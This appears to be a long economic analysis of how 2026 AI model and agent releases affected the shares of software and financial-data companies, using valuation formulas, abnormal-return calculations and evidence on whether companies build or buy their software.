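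By July, Gartner (2026) had estimated that agents working across several programs could put up to $234 billion of spending on business applications at risk by 2030, roughly 20% of what companies will then spend on business applications sold as SaaS. This is an upper limit, not a forecast of what vendors will lose. The estimate is consistent with the firm's February note, since a company can keep its critical systems and still pay for fewer people to use them. Gartner's George Brocklehurst called the change "less an apocalypse and more of a metamorphosis," and the firm expected total software spending to grow by about 12%, as Channel Dive reported.

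### Cheaper rivals

Coding agents also make it easier to start a software company. The Economist names Attio, which sells customer-management software, and Glean, which sells a tool for searching a company's internal data. A startup that needs fewer programmers can charge less, and the established vendor may have to lower its prices too.

A small price cut can sharply reduce a company's profit. A vendor with $100 million in revenue and $80 million in costs makes $20 million. If it has to lower its prices by 10% to keep all its customers, revenue falls to $90 million and profit falls by half, to $10 million.

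Kahn found a precedent in desktop publishing, which let office workers design and print their own documents. It made print shops easier to open, although people had expected it to put commercial printers out of business. The number of print shops in the United States rose to a record 62,000 in 1995. The extra competition then reduced their margins, and many had to merge. The industry survived, but that did not protect the shops' owners from the effects of competition.

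Dan Ives of Wedbush argued that large organisations cannot move their ingrained workflows to new AI tools overnight. He also thought that many would not risk their data in a migration until migrations became safer. Both obstacles make a big customer less likely to switch to a startup soon. They protect the current supplier's prices less well, because a customer can use a rival's offer to negotiate a lower price without switching. They also don't prevent customers from buying fewer seats.

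The Economist was more hopeful. It found in American data that a 10% fall in software prices went with a 20% rise in spending on software, so cheaper software might mean a larger industry. It added that Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow and Workday had together generated almost $30 billion in free cash flow the year before, which they could spend on AI products and on buying startups. These are fair reasons for hope about the industry as a whole and its richest companies, but even in a growing market the new spending could go to a smaller vendor's competitors.

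By August, pessimists had moved from predicting the "death" of software companies to predicting weaker pricing power and higher costs for winning customers, according to Sonnenfeld and colleagues, who reject both predictions.

### Data companies and the work of analysts

The plugin that preceded the sell-off of 3 February was for legal work, but companies that sell financial data were among the hardest hit. Michael Werner, an analyst at UBS, said investors had "cast a very broad net" (Osipovich and Dummett, *AI Threatens a Wall Street Cash Cow*). Investors were guessing which business an AI company would enter next.

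Claude Opus 4.6 gave them a more specific reason two days later. Anthropic recommended it for screening investments, gathering data on a company before a deal and summarising market intelligence. Customers of financial-data companies pay partly for the data and partly for tools for this kind of work.

The companies replied that an AI tool needs their data as much as a human analyst does. David Schwimmer, chief executive of the London Stock Exchange Group, had said the previous October that AI could not replicate or replace its real-time data. He is right about live prices, because a model cannot infer the price of a bond a second ago. But anyone can download an annual report, and a company that charges for finding, tidying and comparing the figures in such reports is selling work that a model can learn to do.

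In February 2026, Opus 4.6 still made so many mistakes with company filings that customers had good reason to pay for figures someone had checked. That reason weakens as models improve. Schwimmer's argument still holds as they do, but only for data that nobody else can supply. And a data company that charges for each analyst who has access would lose revenue if its customers needed fewer analysts, just as any other company that charges per user would.

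### How shares can fall while results hold

Few of these dangers would have shown up in software companies' accounts by February 2026. Ball noted that the companies he follows had generally reported good quarters, and the median company had beaten revenue forecasts by 3%. Shares can still fall after good results, because their value depends on profits many years ahead.

A simple formula shows how this works. If a company's cash flow grows at a constant rate for ever, then

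value = cash flow / (discount rate − growth)

The cash flow is the money the business will produce over the coming year after paying its costs and funding its investments. The discount rate is the annual return investors want for waiting and taking risk. At a rate of 10%, $110 in a year is worth $100 today.

A company that will earn $100 million over the coming year is worth $100 million ÷ 0.05, or $2 billion, at a 10% discount rate and 5% growth. If investors now expect growth of 3%, it is worth $100 million ÷ 0.07, or about $1.43 billion. Its value has fallen 29%, although this year's profit is unchanged.

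The discount rate can do similar harm. Ball wrote that when uncertainty goes up, the discount rate must follow, and he thought uncertainty had gone up a great deal. These are the values of the same company at two discount rates:

| Expected growth | Value at a 10% discount rate | Value at 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.00 billion | $1.67 billion |
| 3% | $1.43 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 1% | $1.11 billion | $1.00 billion |

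An investor who lowers expected growth to 3% and also asks for an 11% return will pay 37.5% less than before.

Proud (2026), in *AI pain trade prices in perpetual purgatory*, ran this kind of calculation backwards to find the growth investors must be expecting. On 10 February, ServiceNow's business was worth $105 billion, including debt. Analysts expected its annual free cash flow to rise from $5.8 billion in 2026 to $10.3 billion in 2029. At a 10% discount rate, the cash flow from those four years was worth $27 billion, so the remaining $78 billion had to come from cash flow from 2030 onwards. That implies long-term growth of 0.9% a year. When the company was worth about $200 billion in 2025, the same method gave 5.7%.

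The median for the 76 software, data and professional-services companies in Proud's study was also 0.9%, which is less than inflation. He concluded that investors expected most of these companies to stagnate rather than collapse. Proud called the analysis very rough. He used one discount rate for very different businesses, and investors may have expected worse results over the next few years than analysts had forecast. If so, their long-run expectations were better than his figures suggest. His employer belongs to Thomson Reuters, whose shares had fallen.

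The formula also implies that slow change at large companies would only partly protect a software company's value. Cortada pointed out that businesses took most of a decade to move to the cloud and four decades to move from COBOL, an old programming language, to newer ones. Ives's objections were also about how soon customers would change. But in the example, if growth slows from 5% to 3% five years later than investors feared, the company is still worth 23% less today. If it slows ten years later, the loss is 18%. Investors would have to believe that growth will not slow at all to restore the old value.

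### What a second strong supplier adds

Most of these arguments would hold even if there were only one AI company. Having two good ones made things worse for software vendors in some ways and better in others.

Competition gives Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to hurry. Anthropic said it had launched more than 30 products and features in January (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity*). The two companies might have moved as fast without each other, but neither could expect customers to wait. Investors have one reason to ask for a higher return when products change this fast, because their judgements about what agents cannot do soon go out of date.

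It also pushes prices down. Anthropic and OpenAI both cut the prices of new models in September 2026. So far, this contradicts The Economist's prediction that AI would become more expensive because its makers were selling it at a loss and OpenAI alone expected to burn $17 billion in 2026. Higher prices would have protected software companies from customers who build their own tools.

Cheap models also help software companies, which buy them to run their own agents. Sonnenfeld and colleagues argue that the models are becoming interchangeable commodities while customer data keeps its value. They are right that a vendor who can choose between Claude and GPT can bargain better than one with a single supplier. But its rivals and customers can buy the same models at the same price. Liu (2026) reported in December for Yicai, a Chinese business news service, that cheaper models and more competitors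 could force down the price of AI applications as well.

Both suppliers also sell directly to the software companies' customers. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers in February, many of whom had come for its programming tools and then bought others, and OpenAI had just launched Frontier. So a vendor that builds its agent on Claude or GPT is paying a company that offers a competing agent to the vendor's own customers. Switching from Anthropic to OpenAI doesn't avoid this, because OpenAI is a competitor too, although a vendor can work with both, as Salesforce now does.

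### Weak returns and total success

In a note of 3 February, Vivek Arya of Bank of America wrote that investors feared both that spending on AI would earn returns too weak for it to continue and that AI would become so useful and widespread that it made existing software obsolete. He argued that the logic of the whole sell-off was flawed because these two things could not both happen. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The tech stock free fall doesn't make any sense, BofA says*, reported the argument, and many people then repeated it in defence of software shares.

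Investors can reasonably worry about both, however, because they do not know which will happen. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI disappoints and a 30% chance that it overwhelms the software industry. A chipmaker's share is worth $50 if AI disappoints and $100 otherwise. A software company's share is worth $50 if AI overwhelms the industry and $100 otherwise. Each share is now worth $85 (0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $50), so both have fallen by 15% from $100 without any investor having to believe that both outcomes will happen. Lichtenberg made much the same objection, describing the falls as a response to uncertainty.

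The two outcomes could both happen. AI could replace a lot of software and still be a poor investment for the companies that pay for it, if competition between those companies keeps prices low and passes most of the benefit to customers.

Arya was defending the shares of chipmakers, which had fallen along with software shares. His point has some merit for chipmakers, because agents would need a lot of chips to take over the work of software companies. It is much less reassuring for owners of software shares. Bank of America forecast that annual spending on AI infrastructure would quadruple to $1.2 trillion by 2030. If that forecast is right, AI will not disappoint, and software investors are left with the outcome they feared, in which agents take over the work of software companies.

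## Share prices around the releases

The financial-data company FactSet fell the most of the companies whose share-price falls reporters linked to Claude Opus 4.6. Reports of its loss on 5 February range from 6.7% to 10%, depending on when the writer looked. Advisor Perspectives' *Anthropic Releases New Model That’s Adept at Financial Research* gives the largest fall, "as much as 10%". *Anthropic's New Model Can Run Financial Analyses. Financial Data Stocks Tumble* (Wolf, 2026) reports the shares down 9.1% at 1:26 p.m. in New York, about 50 minutes after Anthropic's announcement. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic Is a market mover and its latest upgrade supercharges financial analysis* gives a fall of 6.7%, apparently from later, but doesn't state the time. FactSet ended the day down about 7%, according to Pedone's *Software stocks fall for an eighth straight day*.

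| Company | Day's low | 1:26 p.m. | Later count | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactSet | −10% | −9.1% | −6.7% | about −7% |
| S&P Global | none given | −4.2% | −3.1% | about −3% |
| Moody's | none given | −3.3% | −0.7% | none given |
| Nasdaq | none given | −3.7% | −3.5% | about −3% |
| Reported by | Advisor Perspectives | Wolf | Wealth Professional | Pedone |

S&P Global and Moody's sell data and rate borrowers' credit. Nasdaq here means the company that runs the stock exchange and also sells data, not the share index of the same name.

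The early figures overstate the day's losses. FactSet recovered about three percentage points between its low and the close, and Moody's had recovered most of its loss by the time of the later figures.

All these figures compare with Wednesday's closing prices, so they include any losses on Thursday morning before Anthropic's announcement. But Advisor Perspectives reported that S&P Global, Moody's and Nasdaq "turned sharply lower" after the release, and Wolf also placed the drop after the announcement. FactSet also sells tools for financial research, which Anthropic had just recommended Opus 4.6 for. Opus 4.6 therefore probably caused a good part of the fall in these shares.

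Most of that week's loss came before Thursday, though. FactSet was down 16% for the week by Thursday's close, including a 7% fall that day, so it had already lost nearly 10% by Wednesday's close (0.84 ÷ 0.93 = 0.903). The same calculation gives earlier losses of about 11% for S&P Global and 9% for Nasdaq. Investors were already nervous when the model came out. Steve Koenig, an analyst at Macquarie, told clients that investors were "showing little tolerance for anything controversial" about disruption by AI.

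### Software shares before and after the announcements

The overall fall in software shares is harder to connect with either model. The S&P 500's software and services index lost 4.6% on 5 February, its seventh fall in a row, according to CBA Newsroom's *Wall Street ends sharply down as AI worries weigh* (2026). ServiceNow lost 7.6% and Salesforce almost 5%. The S&P 500 lost 1.23% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.59%. In the iShares software fund, 102 of the 114 shares fell.

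Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) covers the market through the day, and *Software's Freefall Continues, Bitcoin Dips To 16-Month Lows* (Cingari, 2026) gives prices from close to the time of the two launches. The launch times below are when each release was first linked on Hacker News.

| New York time | Event | S&P 500 | Software shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 a.m. | news of OpenAI's Frontier | closed | closed |
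| 11:00 a.m. | | −1.3% | none given |
| 11:25 a.m. | | −1.1% | Microsoft −3.4% |
| 12:38 p.m. | Claude Opus 4.6 | none given | none given |
| 12:52 p.m. | | −0.6% | software fund −1.9% (published at 1:15) |
| 1:05 p.m. | | −0.8% | none given |
| 1:08 p.m. | GPT-5.3-Codex | none given | none given |
| 3:00 p.m. | | −1.1% | none given |
| 4:00 p.m. | close | −1.2% | software fund −5.0%, Microsoft −4.95% |

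At 11 a.m., more than an hour and a half before Anthropic's announcement, *Stock Market Update* reported the S&P 500 at 6,793, about five points below its close, so the wider market had already fallen as far as it would by the end of the day. Microsoft, the largest company in the software index, had taken two-thirds of its loss for the day by 11:25, when *Stock Market Update* described it and other software shares as continuing to slide.

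The software fund fell a further 3.2% in the afternoon (0.950 ÷ 0.981 = 0.968), taking its loss from 1.9% to 5.0%, while the S&P 500 lost another 0.6%. If the two models hurt software shares in general that day, the effect should appear in those three hours.

The afternoon's selling may have continued the morning's. Technology shares fell in the morning, recovered towards their opening prices around midday, and then fell steadily until the close. News usually moves a heavily traded share within minutes, so a steady fall does not look like a response to one announcement.

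No share-price move can be linked by its timing to GPT-5.3-Codex alone. In the hours after OpenAI's release, the financial-data shares recovered a little while the software fund fell. An Advisor Perspectives article mentioned both OpenAI's model and the fall in financial shares, but connected the fall only with Anthropic's model. Even minute-by-minute prices would not separate the effects of the two models well, because the companies announced them half an hour apart for much the same kinds of work, and many investors would still have been reading about the first when the second came out.

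Frontier, OpenAI's platform for agents, is a more likely explanation for the morning's share price moves, because investors knew about it before trading began. They had also known about Alphabet's spending plans since Wednesday evening, so the opening prices already reflected both.

Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026) pairs the software rout with the new model. The pairing is reasonable for financial-data shares, but for the rest of the software industry it shows only that the two events happened on the same day.

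### Other news on 5 February

Investors had a lot of other news to react to:

- Alphabet planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, up to twice as much as the year before. Its shares fell as much as 5% in the morning but ended only 0.6% down.
- Amazon lost 4.4% before its own results, then another 10% after the close, when it too projected very large spending.
- New claims for unemployment benefit came to 231,000, against a forecast of 210,000. Job openings in December were the lowest in more than five years.
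- Bitcoin fell about 13%, to below $64,000.
- The chipmaker Qualcomm lost nearly 7% in early trading after a weak forecast, and the fund manager KKR lost 5% after its results missed expectations.

Alphabet's plan fed investors' other fear about AI, that the spending on it would not pay off.

The fall in Bitcoin also distorts the software figures. Cingari found that the biggest losers among software shares early that afternoon were companies tied to cryptocurrency, with Strategy, Mara and CleanSpark each down about 12%. Investors who sold these shares because Bitcoin was falling still added to the loss recorded for software. Bitcoin's loss grew from 9% to 13% between early afternoon and the close, the same hours in which the software fund fell furthest.

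### FactSet's abnormal return

To study the effect of news on a share, economists first take out what the rest of the market did. What remains is the abnormal return. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, uses the standard formula:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Beta, β, is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. Alpha, α, is its average return on a day when the market does not move, which is small enough to ignore over a single day. Google Finance gave FactSet a beta of 0.77 in October 2026. Using the closing figures for 5 February:

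- actual return: −7%
- expected return: 0.77 × −1.23% = −0.95%
- abnormal return: −7% − (−0.95%) = −6.05%

So about six of the seven percentage points were abnormal. A beta from before February would be better, because the October one may partly reflect what happened afterwards, but it would make little difference. Even a beta of 2 leaves an abnormal return of −4.5%.

The choice of market affects the result more. Subtracting the software index's return from FactSet's instead gives an abnormal return of only −2.4% (−7% + 4.6%). FactSet fell about six points more than its usual relation to the S&P 500 would predict, and about two and a half points more than other software shares.

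The effect of Opus 4.6 could be close to either number. If the model pushed down software shares generally, the comparison with the software index leaves out part of its effect. If software shares fell for other reasons, such as Alphabet's spending or the price of Bitcoin, the comparison with the S&P 500 includes losses the model did not cause.

Whether six points is an unusual move for FactSet depends on the period used for comparison. The standard method is to measure the share's ordinary movements over an earlier period. Gong uses the days from about 120 to 20 trading days before an event. For 5 February, that period would end on 7 January, before Anthropic had released Cowork and before most of the winter's sell-off. A six-point move would look extraordinary compared with those calmer months, but it looks less so within the week it happened, since FactSet had lost 10.5% on the Tuesday.

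One day's return shows that investors marked FactSet down far more than the market. The timing of the drop makes Anthropic's announcement a likely reason for some of it, but a single day's return is not enough to separate the announcement's effect from that of everything else investors learned in the same hours. Nor does it show that investors were right about FactSet's future profits. The return also reflects only what investors had not already expected, since anyone who expected Anthropic to release a better model for financial work could have sold earlier in the week.

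### A larger fall after a profit forecast

The software fund rose on Friday 6 February and on the next two trading days. It then lost more than 3% on Wednesday 11 February, as Cingari (2026) reported in *Software Slump Resumes, Bitcoin Plunges To 66,000*. All but five of its more than 100 shares fell that day, with Salesforce, Intuit and ServiceNow each down about 5%. The selling was this widespread even though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had released a new flagship model.

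On 10 February, S&P Global forecast a 2026 profit of $19.40 to $19.65 a share, below the $19.94 analysts had expected. Its shares closed 9.7% lower, according to Biswas and Kalita (2026), in *S&P Global shares fall on weak 2026 forecast, AI concerns*. That was about three times their loss on 5 February, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

The middle of the forecast range was only 2.1% below what analysts had expected, so the share price would have fallen by about 2% if it had moved in line with this year's profit. Investors must also have become more pessimistic about later years, or less willing to pay for uncertain profits. Some of that pessimism was about AI. Analysts at ClearStreet had warned that "the AI anxiety will likely linger" unless the company gave a good explanation. The fall therefore can't be treated as unrelated to AI, but no product launch is needed to explain why it happened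 that day.

The other companies' shares help to tell the two days apart:

| Company | 5 February, close or latest count | 10 February, close |
|---|---|---|
| FactSet | about −7% | +0.8% |
| S&P Global | about −3% | −9.7% |
| Moody's | −0.7% | −6.8% |
| Nasdaq | about −3% | −4.4% |

On 10 February the two credit-rating companies, S&P Global and Moody's, fell most. S&P Global had reported weaker growth in revenue from rating new debt, which is also Moody's business. FactSet, which does not rate debt, fell at first but ended slightly higher. On 5 February FactSet fell most, after Anthropic announced a model for financial research. On both days the largest falls were at the companies whose business the news most directly concerned, which is better evidence about the causes than the size of any one fall.

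### Anthropic's later launches

If Anthropic's products move particular shares, its later launches should do the same, which allows a rough test. The test is biased because reporters are more likely to write about a launch when shares have fallen. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the sell-off through Anthropic's announcements but omits Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was released on 17 February. A proper test would choose the launches in advance and count those that did not move shares.

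On Friday 20 February, Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, which looks for vulnerabilities in software and proposes fixes for a person to review. Shares in security-software companies then fell. Google and OpenAI already had similar tools, CodeMender and Aardvark, so investors were reacting to a familiar kind of product, as they had with the legal plugin. They may have thought Anthropic was more likely to sell it successfully, or they may have been watching Anthropic more closely by then.

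Software shares fell heavily on the following Monday, 23 February. FXStreet's *Despite NASDAQ sell-off, software stocks recoup losses on Thursday* (2026) linked most of the falls to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a report Citrini Research had published the day before. IBM fell by about 13%. Investors were also reading about Anthropic's claims that Claude could modernise programs in COBOL, which many banks and insurers still depend on. IBM earns money from the large computers that run such programs and from maintaining them. The product launch, the gloomy forecast and the COBOL news had all come within four days, and each could have contributed to Monday's fall.

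Gong studied the COBOL news by comparing the abnormal returns (actual minus expected returns) of eight companies that sell services for old systems, including IBM, Accenture and Cognizant, with those of seven large software and infrastructure companies. Over the three trading days around 24 February, the eight did an average of 6.39% worse than expected. IBM's 13% fall would account for about 1.6 points of that average (13 ÷ 8), so the others must have done badly too.

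Gong calls the study exploratory, with good reason. The seven companies he used for comparison include Salesforce and Intuit, whose products Anthropic connected to Claude on 24 February. When their shares rose, the eight companies being studied looked worse by comparison. The heavy software selling on Monday would have had the opposite effect, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The eight companies are also in similar businesses and were studied over the same three days, so their results are closer to one test than to eight.

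A second result fits his explanation less well. Gong thought banks, insurers and payment companies might benefit because replacing their old systems would cost less, but the 16 in his sample did worse than expected by 2.61%. Investors may have thought AI threatened these companies in other ways, or sold their shares for reasons unrelated to COBOL.

On 24 February, Anthropic announced new Cowork plugins that connect to products such as Salesforce, Docusign, Intuit and FactSet. Unlike its earlier news, this suggested that customers would go on using those products, through Claude. Software shares jumped but recovered only part of their losses. According to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, the S&P software and services index was 25% lower on 23 February than on 12 January, when Anthropic introduced Cowork.

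Investors seem to have cared whether Anthropic presented a software company as a partner or as something to replace. If they had been selling simply because Claude could do more, another set of plugins should have pushed share prices down further. But the partnerships may not explain the recovery, since shares often rebound after a steep fall, and the software fund had also risen for three days from 6 February without any such partnership. On Thursday 26 February, a second fund of software shares was up 1.3% while the S&P 500 was down nearly 1%, so the recovery lasted beyond the day of the announcement.

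FactSet's partnership with Anthropic protected its shares only briefly. On 5 May Anthropic introduced ten agents for financial work, which could draft pitch decks, review financial statements and refer cases for compliance checks. FactSet fell as much as 8.1%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026). Morningstar, which sells investment research, had been up that day but then fell more than 3%.

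Morningstar's change of direction shows that the loss was not carried over from the morning. Both figures date from about noon in New York, however, so the 8.1% does not measure the full day's loss. On 5 February, FactSet's low was three percentage points below its close.

FactSet's shares fell the most consistently after Anthropic's releases. They dropped sharply on 3 February after the plugins, on 5 February after Opus 4.6, and on 5 May after the finance agents. When S&P Global's forecast pulled down its peers on 10 February, FactSet ended higher. Anthropic's moves into finance therefore very probably lowered FactSet's share price, at least for a time. No comparable pattern exists for software companies in general or for OpenAI's releases.

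### Twenty-nine releases across the stock market

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) study 29 releases from leading AI developers together, which avoids the problem of picking out memorable days. They used share prices and records from OpenRouter, rather than what each company sells, to infer which companies AI affects. OpenRouter passes users' requests to more than 400 language models and, by their estimate, handles about 2% of the world's AI use.

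They worked in three steps:

1. They combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users on OpenRouter into a single number, which is high when AI use is growing unusually fast.
2. For each American company, they took the previous 13 weeks and estimated how its share price moved with that number, after allowing for the whole market. The result is the company's AI exposure.
3. Every week they ranked the companies by exposure and split them into five groups of about 680.

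When AI use speeds up, shares in the top group tend to rise and shares in the bottom group tend to fall. "Least exposed" therefore does not mean unaffected by AI, which may be hurting the companies in the bottom group.

Over the five days around a release, the top group beat the bottom group by 1.7%. After adjusting for other differences known to affect returns, such as company size, profitability and how well the shares had been doing, the gap was 0.9%. The adjusted gap is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, which means that a gap this large could occur by chance in nearly one case in ten even if releases had no effect.

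The top group also did better in weeks without a release, by 0.34% a week. Investors were evidently changing their minds about AI even between releases, and somewhat faster when a new model came out. Releases from less prominent developers had weaker effects.

The study uses share prices up to March 2026, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex are the kind of release it covers. If both are among its 29 releases, they add little more than one event, because they share the same window of five trading days. If that window is centred on the release date, it runs from 3 to 9 February and begins with the sell-off that followed the legal plugin, two days before either model came out.

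The result also does not isolate software shares, because the groups contain companies from every industry and a software company could be in any of them. Borri and colleagues found the most positive exposure in retail and the most negative in health and non-durable goods, such as food. The gap between groups could have widened because the likely winners rose, even if software shares did not fall. But the researchers remeasured exposure every week, so a software company whose shares kept falling as AI use grew that winter could have been in the bottom group by February. The result would then partly reflect that company's share price.

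AI exposure has sometimes helped a company's shares. Borri and colleagues cite a study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, which found that companies whose employees did work that AI might take over gained about 5% compared with others in the weeks after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT. Those companies could hope to save on staff. Sellers of per-seat software had to fear such savings, because customers with fewer staff need fewer seats.

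### What the prices of OpenAI and Anthropic assume

While software shares fell, investors were paying more for the AI companies. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, and OpenAI raised money at $852 billion in March. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculates how much revenue would justify the $965 billion and $852 billion valuations. The "equity prices" in his subtitle are those of the two AI companies, so his results are only indirectly relevant to software shares.

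He assumes that revenue grows at a steady rate for ten years and solves for the rate that makes the company's future cash worth what investors paid. His main case uses a discount rate of 15% and assumes that a quarter of revenue eventually becomes free cash. Anthropic would then need revenue of $1.47 trillion in the tenth year, which means growing by 41% a year from its sales in spring 2026. OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion, which means growing by 49% a year from its sales at that time.

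Most of the value lies even further off. In Anthropic's case:

- free cash in year ten: 25% of $1.469 trillion = $367 billion
- value in year ten of all later cash, growing at 2% a year: $367 billion × 1.02 ÷ (0.15 − 0.02) = $2.88 trillion
- value today: $2.88 trillion ÷ 1.15¹⁰ = $712 billion

About 74% of the $965 billion therefore depends on cash from after year ten.

With a discount rate of 10% and a cash margin of 40%, the two companies would together need to earn $733 billion a year instead of $2.79 trillion. Peterson thinks it would be hard but possible to earn this from subscriptions and paid access to their models. He also looks at other sources, such as stakes in other businesses and royalties on drugs that AI helps discover.

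Business software could supply only part of the higher figure, $2.79 trillion. Gartner's July 2026 estimate implies that companies will spend nearly $1.2 trillion on rented business applications in 2030. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI took all of that, it would be less than half of the higher figure, though the dates are about six years apart. The lower figure is about 60% of the 2030 spending. So the high prices of the AI companies do not by themselves imply that investors expect them to take the software companies' revenue. The money could come from software budgets, but also from wages, medicine or products that nobody sells yet.

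## Evidence from the buyers of software

Investors who sold software shares in February 2026 were guessing what customers would do over many years. By autumn, surveys and spending figures provided early evidence of what they were doing. Some companies had used coding agents to build tools they would otherwise have bought, but spending on purchased software was still growing fast. Nobody had measured how much revenue vendors had lost because customers built their own tools.

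### Why cheaper code may not be enough

*The Customer Is the Builder*, by Malo, Yu and Qiu of the University of Utah, compares the costs of buying and building for one customer and one job. The customer needs to build only the functions it uses, which for a firm with a professional image editor might be cropping pictures and removing backgrounds.

Over a given period, the two costs are:

buying = price + integration + administration + lock-in

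building = implementation + checking + migration + hosting + maintenance + expected failures

Integration means connecting the program to the firm's other systems, and lock-in is the cost of depending on a supplier that is hard to leave. Expected failures are the cost of a failure multiplied by its likelihood. Building makes sense if it costs less in total than buying, after allowing for things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust.

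The formulas list what someone would have to measure, and the researchers did not estimate the amounts. The following numbers are invented. A company pays $24,000 a year for a program that handles expense claims. Over three years, buying costs $72,000 for the subscription, $6,000 for integration, $9,000 for administration and $3,000 for lock-in, or $90,000 in total. Building its own program would cost:

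| Three-year cost (invented) | Before agents | Coding 90% cheaper | Checking and maintenance also halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| implementation | $100,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| checking | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| migration | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| hosting | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| maintenance | $45,000 | $45,000 | $22,500 |
| expected failures (10% chance of losing $100,000) | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
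| **total** | **$194,000** | **$104,000** | **$71,500** |

Cutting the cost of coding by 90% nearly halves the cost of building the program, but the company should still buy. This holds even if agents write the code for free, because the other costs of building come to $94,000. Building becomes cheaper only when agents also reduce the work of checking and maintaining the program.

The vendor is worse off even if the customer stays. Before agents, it could have raised its three-year price by up to $104,000, or 144%, without making it cheaper for the customer to build the software. With cheap coding, it can raise the price by only $14,000, or 19%. A count of cancelled contracts would not show this loss of pricing power.

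The cost of writing code has fallen. On Aider, a coding benchmark, the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the tasks cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. It is less clear whether the other costs of software are falling. Malo and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which developers using the AI coding tool Cursor worked faster at first, but their code became more complex and stayed that way. Complex code usually costs more to maintain.

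Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, cites a common rule of thumb that running, maintaining and eventually retiring a program takes 60% to 80% of its lifetime cost. If development makes up 30% of the lifetime cost and agents cut the development cost by 90%, the lifetime cost falls by 27%. The rule comes from books published between 1980 and 2002, so it may not hold for software that agents maintain. Klotz expects agents to do some of the maintenance but also to add new costs, such as model fees and extra checks on the agents' code.

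Companies also need rules about who may build what. In a survey for the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026), 93% of senior leaders at organisations investing in AI said a proper governance framework was necessary before employees could safely build software in-house.

### What companies are likeliest to build

Klotz sorts business software by how complex it is, how specific it is to one firm, and how heavily the law regulates it:

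| Type of software | Examples | Klotz's advice |
|---|---|---|
| commodity utilities | internal tools, simple reports, basic workflow automation | build by default |
| custom applications that set a firm apart | customer-facing features, the firm's own analytics | consider building first |
| regulated standard applications | health records, financial reporting | buy by default |
| mission-critical systems of record | core banking, supply-chain platforms | buy, and build only add-ons |

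Agents are good at the first type because the requirements are clear and the program stands mostly alone. The second type suits in-house development because a vendor's standard product is a poor fit for a firm's particular needs. Vendors of regulated software have spent years collecting certificates and audit records. A company that builds its own is also legally responsible for errors in the code, since the makers of AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for it. Systems of record also have deep connections to other programs, which agents handle less well.

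None of this helps a company that lacks people who can direct agents and check their work. In Klotz's view, a company without enough of that skill cannot realistically build any type of software itself.

His advice is consistent with Gartner's February note on the applications that manage critical operations, but vendors of those applications could still lose sales. He expects companies to keep a vendor's core system and build the modules around it, so a customer could keep paying for the core and buy none of the vendor's newer products.

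Klotz derived his types from economic theory and did not test them on companies' decisions. He acknowledges that weighing the factors differently could change the advice for borderline cases. He also based his advice on what agents could do in early 2026, and more kinds of software may become worth building as agents improve.

### Plenty of substitutes, few of them finished

A company can adapt open-source software, which anyone may copy and change, instead of building from scratch. Malo and colleagues chose 12 commercial products, including Photoshop, Grammarly, Notion and Trello, and looked for open-source projects that do the same main job. They fixed the list before searching to avoid picking only products with well-known substitutes.

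They found 575 possible substitutes. This is an upper bound, because the screening relied partly on keywords and nobody has checked all the matches. Only 45 projects both named the commercial product in their description and had been bookmarked by at least 50 users on GitHub, where programmers share code.

About a third of the 575 substitutes appeared after February 2025, when Anthropic first previewed Claude Code, so most are older than today's coding agents. The newer ones are concentrated where one would expect from Klotz's types. All six substitutes for Screen Studio, a simple screen recorder, appeared after that date. No new substitutes appeared for QuillBot, which rephrases text. Its customers may not need any, because a chatbot can do some of the same work without anyone building a program.

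A vendor loses revenue to a project on GitHub only when a customer uses the project and buys less from the vendor. Malo and colleagues cite work by Demirer and colleagues, who found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use.

The Craft suite is a recent example. Between 30 September and 7 October 2026, its makers started 12 open-source applications to compete with Photoshop, Acrobat, Word, Excel, AutoCAD and other well-known programs. After 12 days of public development, the suite had 2.6 million lines of code, compared with the roughly 100,000 lines that Carlini's agents wrote for their compiler in two weeks the previous winter. At least 61% of the changes carried a credit for an AI tool, most often Claude Opus 5.5.

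The makers rate the applications a median of 50% ready for real work, with ratings from 38% for the AutoCAD substitute to 62% for the Adobe Illustrator substitute. Nine applications are in alpha, an early test stage, and three have not reached it. The press complained of missing features and heavy memory use. People downloaded the suite's files more than 4 million times, but that count includes automatic updates.

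Malo and colleagues chose the suite because it was unusually fast, so it shows roughly what was possible in autumn 2026 but provides little evidence about ordinary companies. Its Photoshop substitute alone had 225 contributors, far more than most companies could assign to an internal tool.

### Spending on purchased software

American national accounts divide companies' software investment into packaged software, custom software written to order by outside firms, and software that companies write for themselves. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of the total in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025. The in-house share fell from 14.0% to 13.3%, continuing the long decline The Economist had described. By subtraction, custom software fell from 39.7% to 37.1%, so most of packaged software's gain in share came from custom software.

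The figures are limited as evidence against a shift from buying software to building it. They stop in 2025, before Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex existed, and cover only the first year of coding agents.

Second, government statisticians value in-house software by what companies pay the developers who write it. Suppose a company pays ten developers a total of $2 million a year, and they finish three tools one year and nine the next, when they use agents. The statisticians record $2 million of in-house software in both years. If an accountant makes a tool with Claude in an afternoon, the statisticians may record nothing.

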